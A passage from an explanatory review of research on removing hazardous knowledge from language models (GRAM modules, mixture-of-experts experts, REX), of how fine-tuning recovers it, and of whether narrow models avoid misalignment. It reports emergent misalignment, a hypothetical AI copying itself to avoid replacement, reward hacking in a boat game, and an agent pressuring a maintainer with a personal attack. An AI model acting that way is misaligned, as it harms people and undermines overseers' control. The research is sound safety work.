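Roland and colleagues measure performance by loss, the average error in predicting text. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the same difference in loss can mean very different things for two subjects or two model sizes. They therefore convert it into training time. They train an ordinary network of the same size on all the data (the baseline), record its loss on each subject as training proceeds, and fit a curve to the results. The compute ratio is

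(training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss) / (training steps in the baseline's whole run).

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 3.0 after 6,000 steps and 2.9 at the end. If another model's virology loss is 3.0 after its virology module is removed, its ratio is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. It does as well on virology as the baseline did after 60% of its training, so the removal is only partial. This doesn't mean the model has kept 60% of the facts, because a network probably learns the general features of scientific writing early and the details of a subject later.

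A ratio of 1 on a subject means the model matches the baseline, and a ratio near 0 means it has learned almost nothing useful for predicting text on that subject. A filtered model, trained without any virology papers, still scores well above 0 on virology because it has learned English and some biology from other text. Its ratio is therefore a fairer target than 0 for judging removal.

The ratio also measures the trade-off in choosing the spread probability. When Roland and colleagues raised this probability from 0 to 1 in the test on children's stories, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics they kept, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics they removed. At a probability of 1, the ratio on the removed topics reached 0.97 after a recovery test, so the modules had isolated almost nothing. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

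### The test on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general scientific papers. Each of the four sensitive subjects had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The data for three of them came from research papers, so the core data also included papers. Otherwise a model might have done badly on virology only because it had never seen the format of a scientific article.

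Roland and colleagues compared five profiles: the core alone, and the core with one of the four subjects added. They produced the same profiles by filtering, by unlearning, and with low-rank adapters. For the adapters, they trained a model on the core data alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. Each add-on changes the model's large tables of weights through a pair of much smaller tables. For unlearning, they used MaxEnt, which evens out a finished model's predictions on an unwanted subject.

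The table gives average compute ratios. Higher is better for general text and retained subjects, and lower is better for removed subjects.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after recovery test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
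| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did, though its general performance fell slightly. It did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to training on all the subjects at once, since learning one can help with another. The training schedule may also have helped, because they showed GRAM the specialized text at three or four times its share of the data.

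In the recovery test, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and took the best result. Unlearning, which had looked the most thorough before the test, was by far the worst after it. GRAM recovered slightly more than the filtered models. The test represents an attacker with little data, though. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and Roland and colleagues expect a much larger set to partly restore even a filtered model.

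The averages also combine very different results for individual subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. A model without its cybersecurity module could therefore still predict cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did after three quarters of its training. With low-rank adapters, the ratio for cybersecurity was 0.72 even though the underlying model had never trained on those papers, so most of what it needed to predict them must have come from general text and code. The module is therefore probably not the cause of GRAM's high ratio. Knowledge of Lisp was easier to remove, perhaps because its unusual syntax shares little with other programming languages.

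### Where low-rank adapters fell behind

Adapters matched GRAM in the main test and are simpler, because the developer trains an ordinary filtered model and then adds the adapters. In an earlier abstract, which used a different name for GRAM, Roland and colleagues claimed that the method preserved capabilities better than adapters. Their later results are more modest, and they call adapters a strong baseline when the data mix is well chosen.

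In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped the two kinds of parts, using adapters as the modules in GRAM and small blocks of neurons as the add-ons to a filtered model, and found little difference. How a model's knowledge is divided among its parts seems to depend more on when each part is trained, and on which text, than on how the part is built.

Adapters did worse when a profile included several subjects. With all four adapters on, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 for general text. With all four GRAM modules on, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 for virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 for general text, even though GRAM never trained with more than one module on at a time. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better. The comparison leaves out the ten profiles with two or three modules on.

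The other difference appeared when Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data for 400-million-parameter models. For filtering and adapters, they treated the unlabeled text as core text, so the shared weights learned from any virology in it. For GRAM, they switched on every module and trained the whole network on the unlabeled text. With all modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for the other two methods.

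The proposed explanation for the result is absorption, in which a module that has specialized in virology from labeled papers also takes up most of what the network learns from unlabeled virology papers. This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

But it shrank in the recovery test, where GRAM rose to 0.76 while the filtered model stayed at 0.85. The experiment was also easier than real use because half the labels were hidden at random. A real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document, and the labeled examples may not prepare a module for those.

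### What happens as models grow

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data along with the size. In these runs they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's average ratio on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering and adapters showed almost the same decline. The researchers suspect that a small model mostly learns general features of language from any text, while a large one gets more of its skill in a subject from that subject's own literature and so loses more without it. The two largest sizes had only one run each, so their exact figures are less certain.

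Recovery also became harder as the models grew. After fine-tuning, the smallest GRAM model predicted the removed subjects better than the baseline did, with a ratio of 1.09, while the largest reached only 0.45. Part of this improvement arises because the test used the same half million tokens at every size. That was more than a fifth of the smallest model's original training text on a subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. An attacker who can collect more text for a larger model would find recovery easier than it was in this test.

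The ratio also compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they are supposed to lack. A developer who worries about what a model can do, rather than how far it trails an unrestricted model of the same size, can't assume that removal gets safer as models grow.

Marosi and Antal (2026) give another reason for caution in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models without the learning signal for one skill, such as getting out of check in chess, and restored it later. As the models improved at everything else, they fell further behind models that had trained on the skill, which fits the trend in GRAM. But they also needed less and less data to catch up. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the training a new network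 would have needed, or up to 7.5% counting a short warm-up on other data. They took much longer to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, so they must have picked up much of the real skill from the rest of the game. A model with 7 billion parameters similarly regained skill in the programming language Rust.

The two findings are compatible. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of text and measured the level it reached, whereas Marosi and Antal measured how much text a model needed to reach a fixed level. Larger models may lose more when a subject is missing and still need less training to recover it, as a share of the training needed from scratch. Marosi and Antal didn't test removable modules, but a GRAM model with a module deleted closely resembles a filtered model, so the same effect probably applies to it.

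In an online discussion, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves or learn it from a long prompt. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues replied that it would, because the user would have to supply a great deal of virology, which takes more computation, and the developer of a closed model could notice the material and step in. A developer can't do this with open weights.

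### What sixteen profiles cost

With four optional modules, GRAM supplies all 16 profiles from one training run, while filtering needs 16 runs. In general, k optional subjects take 2^k runs with filtering and about the equivalent of one with GRAM, so ten subjects would require 1,024 filtered models.

Few developers would want that many. Filtering needs five training runs to produce the five profiles in the main test, so GRAM, which needs one, cut the training required by a factor of five. A company that wants only a public version and an unrestricted one would save one run.

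GRAM has drawbacks too. Roland and colleagues shortened its training slightly so that it used no more computation than the baseline, and its ratio of 0.96 on general text is equivalent to losing about 4% of a training run. The four modules add nearly 200 million parameters to a model of 800 million, although a copy uses only the modules that are switched on. But the developer can run every profile from one set of weights instead of keeping a separate model for each. A module can also be partly switched on. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's weight from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose smoothly and general performance stayed the same.

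The number of modules can also grow. On children's stories, Roland and colleagues went from 4 removable topics to 20 without a drop in general performance, though removal became somewhat less complete because each topic had less text. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own set of 100 neurons, drawn from a shared pool of 8,000 in each layer. The sets overlap, so the network doesn't need a separate block for every article.

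Switching off an article's neurons mostly removed facts that appeared only in that article and left facts that other articles also contained. This suits a publisher who wants one work removed, but it is less suitable for a dangerous subject, because knowledge found in many papers would stay in the shared part of the network. A developer would have to treat the whole subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books in another experiment.

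### Limits of the evidence

Modules can't separate subjects that depend on the same knowledge. If an attacker needs only what any good programmer knows, neither deleting the cybersecurity module nor filtering will help.

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and nobody has tried the method in a production training pipeline. Anthropic has not used it in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

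All the GRAM models had also only been pretrained. Nobody knows whether training such a model further to follow instructions and refuse requests would strengthen or weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) used gradient routing after pretraining to confine cheating on tasks to removable weights, but it didn't test whether modules created during pretraining survive such training.

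Finally, all the results for GRAM are measurements of loss. Loss generally tracks performance on practical tasks, and in sample sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, deleting a module mainly increased the error on specialist words such as "fission", not on ordinary words. But loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can still answer an attacker's questions. A moderate rise could mean that the model has lost the dangerous details or that it has merely become less fluent in the subject's vocabulary. To find out which, researchers would have to test the models on questions like those in WMDP, which Shilov and colleagues didn't do because their models were too small for the scores to mean much.

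## Whether the experts in mixture-of-experts models divide by subject

GRAM adds removable blocks of neurons to a network, but many large language models already contain blocks that switch on and off. These models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls this design the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

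Despite the name, experts in standard mixture-of-experts models don't divide the work neatly by subjects such as biology and law. If they did, a developer could remove a dangerous subject from a finished model by deleting the right expert. But researchers have trained models whose experts do group by subject, and have added experts to existing models to hold hazardous knowledge.

### How the router chooses experts

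Mixture-of-experts models are designed to save computation. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the neurons in every layer, so a bigger network needs more computation for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight experts and uses two of them for each token. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token.

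When a token reaches a layer, the network represents it as a list of numbers, x, which reflects both the token and the text before it. The layer then works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a table of weights to get one score for each expert.
2. It selects the K experts with the highest scores (top-K selection). In Mixtral, K is 2.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights.
4. The selected experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights.

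The output of the layer is

y = Σ_{i∈T} g_i(x) E_i(x)

Here T is the set of selected experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is its weight. In Mixtral, the weight is e raised to the expert's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the selected experts. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so two neighboring words in a virology paper may go to different experts.

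Nobody assigns the experts their jobs. The router and the experts learn together, and without a correction the router tends to favor a few experts, which then get more training and become even more useful to it. Uneven use also slows the model down, because developers often put the experts on different chips. They therefore add a penalty to the training objective, the load-balancing loss:

L = N Σ_i f_i P_i

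N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. Suppose there are eight experts and each token goes to only one. If the router uses them all equally, every f_i and P_i is 1/8, and the loss is 1. If it sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the loss is 8.

### What the experts specialize in

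To check whether Mixtral's experts had specialized by subject, Jiang and colleagues counted how often the router chose each expert for different kinds of text. The distribution was nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts, and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text than to its subject. For example, it often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and in some layers it always sent the spaces that indent code to one expert.

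The load-balancing loss may be part of the reason experts don't divide more by subject. Training programs usually compute it separately on each group of chips, over the few pieces of text that group is processing. If those are all program code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead computed the balance over the much larger and more varied batch of text that all the chips process together. The router could then send code mostly to some experts and literature to others, as long as the total was even. Under the usual method, no expert's selection frequency rose above 0.15 on code or mathematics. With the larger batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The models also did better on general tests, so some division by subject seems to help performance.

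Expert use varies more clearly by subject in some other models than in Mixtral. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reported such variation. They suspect that Mixtral's experts look so alike because its developers probably built it from a network they had already trained. They also show that tokens with similar internal representations must get similar router scores. The representation depends mostly on the token itself in the early layers and more on the context in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Even so, texts on unrelated subjects sometimes used almost identical experts in the deeper layers.

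Two research teams looked for finer divisions. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text on which each was most active. They concluded that an expert typically performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that each expert's work was less unified. The researchers identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped those features by meaning. If experts were subject specialists, all 20 would fall into one group. On average they fell into about 11 groups, compared with nearly 17 if the features had been assigned at random. The teams disagree about how coherent an expert's work is, but neither found experts that each cover a broad subject.

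Newer work explains how some experts can favor a subject without containing all of it. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron in six models contributed to the output on text such as code, mathematics and medicine. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. Two samples from the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15 to 24%. Two randomly chosen sets would share about 6%. Subjects therefore have characteristic neurons, but these are spread over many experts that also serve other subjects.

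Deleting whole experts is a crude way to remove a subject. Zhou and colleagues looked at the neurons that ranked highly for only one subject and found that 66 to 83% of them were in experts where such neurons were overrepresented. Most of a subject's top neurons also ranked highly for at least one other subject. Deleting the experts that a model uses most for medicine would therefore miss some of its medical neurons and damage other skills.

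### Experts with preset subjects

A developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which expert learns what. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues gave every layer eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, each document's label determined which expert learned from it, so the model didn't need a learned router or a load-balancing loss. After training, a developer could add an expert for a new source, combine several, or delete one.

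Gururangan and colleagues call the model only partially disentangled. Its experts share attention layers trained on all eight sources. Documents were also labeled by source rather than subject, so a web page about medicine trained the expert for web text. At small sizes, the design predicted text better than an ordinary network. At the largest size, 1.3 billion parameters per chip, using only the expert that matched the source did no better than an ordinary network, though combining experts helped slightly.

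In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) developed preset experts for organizations that can't share their data. Each organization gets a copy of a model trained on public text and adds one new expert. It trains only that expert and the row of the router's table that determines when the expert is used. Experts and rows from several organizations can then combine into one model without further training. Shi and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of text, including news, code and academic papers, in models of up to 37 billion parameters. The combined model did 41% better than the public model on average across 31 tasks.

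FlexOlmo, unlike DEMix, guarantees that deleting an organization's expert and its router row completely removes the influence of that organization's data, because no other part of the model learned from it. This is useful to a hospital that withdraws its records, but it doesn't guarantee that the model loses all knowledge of a subject. If the public text includes virology papers, deleting an expert trained on a private virology collection leaves whatever the public model had already learned about virology.

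### How EMO groups experts without labels

If the subjects are preset, someone has to choose the right divisions beforehand and label the training data. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead lets the divisions emerge during training. It relies on a document usually staying on one subject, which means its tokens should be able to share a small group of experts.

In a standard model, each token can go to any expert. In EMO, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document, and the experts with the highest averages form the document's pool. Each token can use only experts from that pool. For example, a document might get 32 of the model's 128 experts, and each of its tokens would use eight of them. The training program picks the pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with pools of only one size did poorly with subsets of other sizes.

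Load balancing over only a few documents conflicts with the rule because it pushes tokens from the same document toward different experts. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the experts over a large batch, as Qiu and colleagues had done.

They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token, on 1 trillion tokens. They trained a standard mixture-of-experts model on the same data for comparison. The full models scored as follows, in percent:

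| Test | Standard model | EMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching overall, but EMO did slightly worse on everything except MMLU.

The difference was much larger when they kept only part of each model. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they used some of the questions, usually several hundred, to find the experts that the router favored. They then deleted the other experts and tested the model on the remaining questions. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept 25% of the experts and by about 3 when they kept 12.5%. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points. Guessing gets 25% of MMLU questions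 right, so a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model little better than chance.

Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts they were routed to. The standard model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions or definite articles, while EMO's groups had themes such as health, news reporting and US politics.

Developers who already have a standard model can get part of this effect. Wang and colleagues applied the pool rule to a finished standard model for a final 50 billion tokens of training. With only a quarter of the experts kept for each subject, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, down from 42.3% with all of them. This loss was smaller than the standard model's but larger than EMO's.

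### A subset that suffices for its subject

These results show that a small group of EMO's experts is enough to answer questions on a subject. They don't show that the group lacks knowledge of other subjects, or that the rest of the model lacks knowledge of that one.

Someone who wants to run a mathematics assistant on a small computer only needs the mathematics subset to do mathematics. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to know whether that subset can still answer questions about viruses. If the developer planned to release the whole model without its virology experts, they would need to know whether the remaining experts can answer those questions. Wang and colleagues did not test either case. They suggest that developers could switch off experts for biomedical knowledge or adult content, but only as a direction for future work.

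The subsets of experts for different subjects probably overlap a lot. The main results on MMLU cover 16 subject groups, and a subset with 25% of the 128 experts has about 32. Sixteen subsets of that size have about 512 places in total, so the average expert must belong to about four of them. Deleting one subject's subset would therefore remove experts that other subjects use. One expert in each layer also processes every token, and all subjects share the attention layers. The early layers show little division by subject.

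On MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which don't belong to a single subject, EMO's small subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch, which suggests that the subsets lose some breadth. But a developer can't tell from this how much any particular subject has weakened. To test that directly, a developer could delete one subject's experts, measure performance on that subject and on others, and then run a recovery test.

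### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did delete experts and measure what was lost. Their method, REX, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, so it doesn't require the new pretraining run that GRAM does. They add eight experts to every layer, train the model to use them for a hazardous subject, and delete them before releasing it. The training has three components:

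1. **Expert expansion.** The researchers count how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference in favor of hazardous text. The copies become the added experts, and the researchers scale down the originals to weaken what they know.
2. **Selective gradient masking.** As in the method of Shilov and colleagues, hazardous text can change only the parts reserved for it, which here are the added experts. General text changes only the original experts, and both kinds of text change the router. While the model trains on general text, the added experts are unavailable, so the original experts have to manage without them.
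3. **Routing differentiation.** Two penalties train the router to separate the two kinds of text. One encourages it to give the added experts a large share of the weight on hazardous text (at least 75% in most tests) and no more than 2% on general text. The other keeps the added experts out of the top-K selection on general text.

Jin and colleagues applied this to three open-weight models (Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4). After training, the added experts received 65 to 76% of the weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17 to 27%.

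With its added experts, the final version of Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the original model's 83.2%. Removing the added experts lowered that score to 32.4%, but lowered the MMLU score only from 80.1% to 77.2%. A developer could therefore give approved users the full version and release the version without the added experts to the public.

The original Qwen3.5 scored 82.4% on MMLU, however, so the whole process lowered the score by 5.2 points. More than half of this drop came from ten biology and health subjects, where the average score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, so the public version would be noticeably worse for a medical student.

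### The cleanup after deletion

Deleting the added experts lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology questions from 81.8% to only 62.9%, so much of the hazardous knowledge was still in the original experts or in parts that all subjects share. Jin and colleagues then applied the unlearning method RMU to what was left, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The 48.4-point difference is between two versions that had both gone through this unlearning, and it shows that the added experts can supply the missing knowledge.

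Still, the added experts held more of that knowledge than other experts. In Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at about 78.9%. The combination also worked better than unlearning alone, which left the original Qwen3.5 with a score of 41.6% when Jin and colleagues used the same settings.

Deletion contributed less in cybersecurity, where it lowered Gemma 4's score from 49.6% to 48.1%. The cleanup accounted for nearly all of the further fall to 29.4%. Jin and colleagues had far less hazardous text on cybersecurity than on biology, so they trained on only about 7 million tokens before the deletion, compared with about 160 million in biology. In all three cybersecurity tests, as in Qwen3.5's biology test, they also trained only the router and the original experts during this training, keeping the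 added experts fixed.

### What happened after fine-tuning

To test whether the removal would last, Jin and colleagues trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. Qwen3.5's score on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. It rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with a separately tuned version of RMU, the best of nine unlearning methods they compared.

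But Jin and colleagues left the REX model's added experts attached during this fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. The router could send related material to those experts, so deleting them also removed some of what the model had relearned. A developer could realistically do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the added experts and can only fine-tune what remains. When Jin and colleagues tested that case, the scores rose much further. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that each version answered correctly.

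| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, fine-tuned before deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned after deletion | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Cleanup alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

REX does better than the cleanup alone, even when the fine-tuning comes last. But Qwen3.5 regained about 31 points from text not meant to teach it biology, so its weights probably still held much of the knowledge.

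Jin and colleagues report no recovery test that uses hazardous text, as an attacker would. They also don't compare the public version with a model that never learned the subject, a comparison Lee and colleagues made in their unlearning experiments. They measured hazardous knowledge only with WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so the rise from 32.4% to 42.8% could come partly from better guessing.

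## Whether narrow models are less likely to be misaligned

Some researchers hope that narrow models are less prone to misalignment as well as harder to misuse. They base this hope mainly on an argument about abilities that narrow models lack. Most of the relevant experiments involve general models fine-tuned on a narrow task, and they show that this fine-tuning can make a model behave badly far outside the task.

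### The argument from missing abilities

Suppose an AI system copied itself to another company's servers so that its developer couldn't replace it. To do this, it would need at least four things:

1. Broad knowledge of the world, including what servers, companies and passwords are.
2. Awareness of its own situation, such as the fact that it is a program and that the people who run it may replace it.
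3. Long-range planning, because the copying takes many steps and a mistake in any of them could give it away.
4. The ability to act, such as access to a network and permission to run commands.

According to the argument, a narrow model lacks at least one of these, so it can't pursue such an aim. For example, a model that predicts protein shapes takes in a sequence of amino acids and returns coordinates. Information about its developer doesn't help with this task, and the model has no way to act on it.

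If harmful independent action needs all four, a developer only has to withhold one. But training doesn't determine whether a model has the fourth, because a customer can connect a model that only answers questions to a web browser and a company's files, which lets it act. The other three are harder to add after training, so the argument depends mostly on them.

### Aguirre's three properties

In a related argument, the physicist Anthony Aguirre says in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing tasks well).

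| Properties | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality | A small language model |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| Autonomy and generality | A personal assistant of limited ability |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car |
| Generality and intelligence | A highly capable system that mostly just answers questions |

Aguirre considers systems with only one of the three properties the least problematic. He also accepts systems with any two, though he thinks they carry more risk and will take major effort to manage. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

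He calls the systems he accepts "tool AI". The category is broader than narrow models, because a general model also counts if people keep making the important decisions and its autonomous parts have guaranteed limits. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

Aguirre's case for narrow systems is that their scope is predictable. A leading chess program makes moves that no human can foresee, but it only plays chess. GPT-4, by contrast, learned to predict text and gained many abilities that its developers didn't intend or expect. However, Aguirre says that predictable scope is just another way to define narrow AI. If so, a narrow system stays within its scope by definition, and it remains uncertain whether a model good enough for a valuable job can be narrow.

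He also concedes that the three properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. It may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. He mentions two possible approaches, training models that plan poorly and building systems that avoid questions about what to do, but gives no test results for either. Developers have since made their general models more autonomous by running them as agents.

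### Harm that needs no general abilities

A system can pursue the wrong aim without broad knowledge, self-awareness or long-range plans. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course, and assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program learned to circle a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. Its boat crashed, caught fire and didn't finish the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

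This counts as misalignment, because the developers wanted the program to race. It was harmless because the program could only steer a boat in a game. The same kind of fault in a narrow system that trades shares or controls a power grid could do a lot of damage. So narrowness doesn't stop a system from exploiting a badly specified objective, but it does limit how the system can do so. For example, the boat program couldn't have broken into the computer that kept the score.

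### Jobs that sound narrow

The argument also assumes that a model can do useful work without the abilities on the list. Michaud and colleagues think some domains, including driving, don't require training on a large body of general text. But Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough to be safe.

Running a company's software takes much more. The model has to read complaints in ordinary language, work out which customers a failure affects, plan a repair that may take days, and change live systems. It also needs information about its own situation, such as which changes it may make and who must approve the rest. A model that does this job well has each of the four abilities to some degree.

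The developer could still reduce the risk of misuse by leaving virology out of such a model, but a model doesn't need virology to sabotage a database. GRAM's removable modules divide knowledge by subject, whereas the argument about misalignment concerns abilities that people use in almost every subject.

Giving a general model a narrow job doesn't remove these abilities either. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. Its task was programming, but the model it ran on could also write articles about people.

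### Fine-tuning a general model on bad code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a general model on one task can change far more than its skill at that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it.

According to Nature Asia's press note on the study (2026), the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humanity and harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They also found it in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming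 model from Alibaba.

They used control datasets to find out what caused it. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone was not enough to make the models misaligned on those questions. It seemed to matter that the assistant was harming the user without their knowledge.

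In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
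| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so some of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning itself. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge after training on insecure code, so they are unlikely to have merely become less competent.

Other models are much less susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested for eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

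Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, for example, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, so the near-zero result may only mean that the method had little effect on that model. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its average.

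The insecure-code dataset had a surprisingly small effect in these tests. When Domingues and colleagues asked the eight models the eight questions from the original study, the average share of misaligned answers rounded to zero. The dataset did increase discrimination, which those questions mostly do not detect.

Small details of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few examples of good behavior seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the researchers could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. Emergent misalignment is a real risk when developers fine-tune a general model, but nobody can yet predict how strongly a given model and dataset will produce it.

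### Why the bad behavior spreads

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, or personas, from human writing, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Secretly giving users flawed code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on such code moves the model toward that character, which also answers other questions badly. Costa and Vicente cite a study that found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern increased emergent misalignment, and weakening it reduced the misalignment.

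The researchers think the model also becomes worse at telling personas apart. They had each model answer a questionnaire about moral views while playing 100 different personas. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The personas became cruder, but only part of the change was due to the harmful data, since training on secure code also raised the rate.

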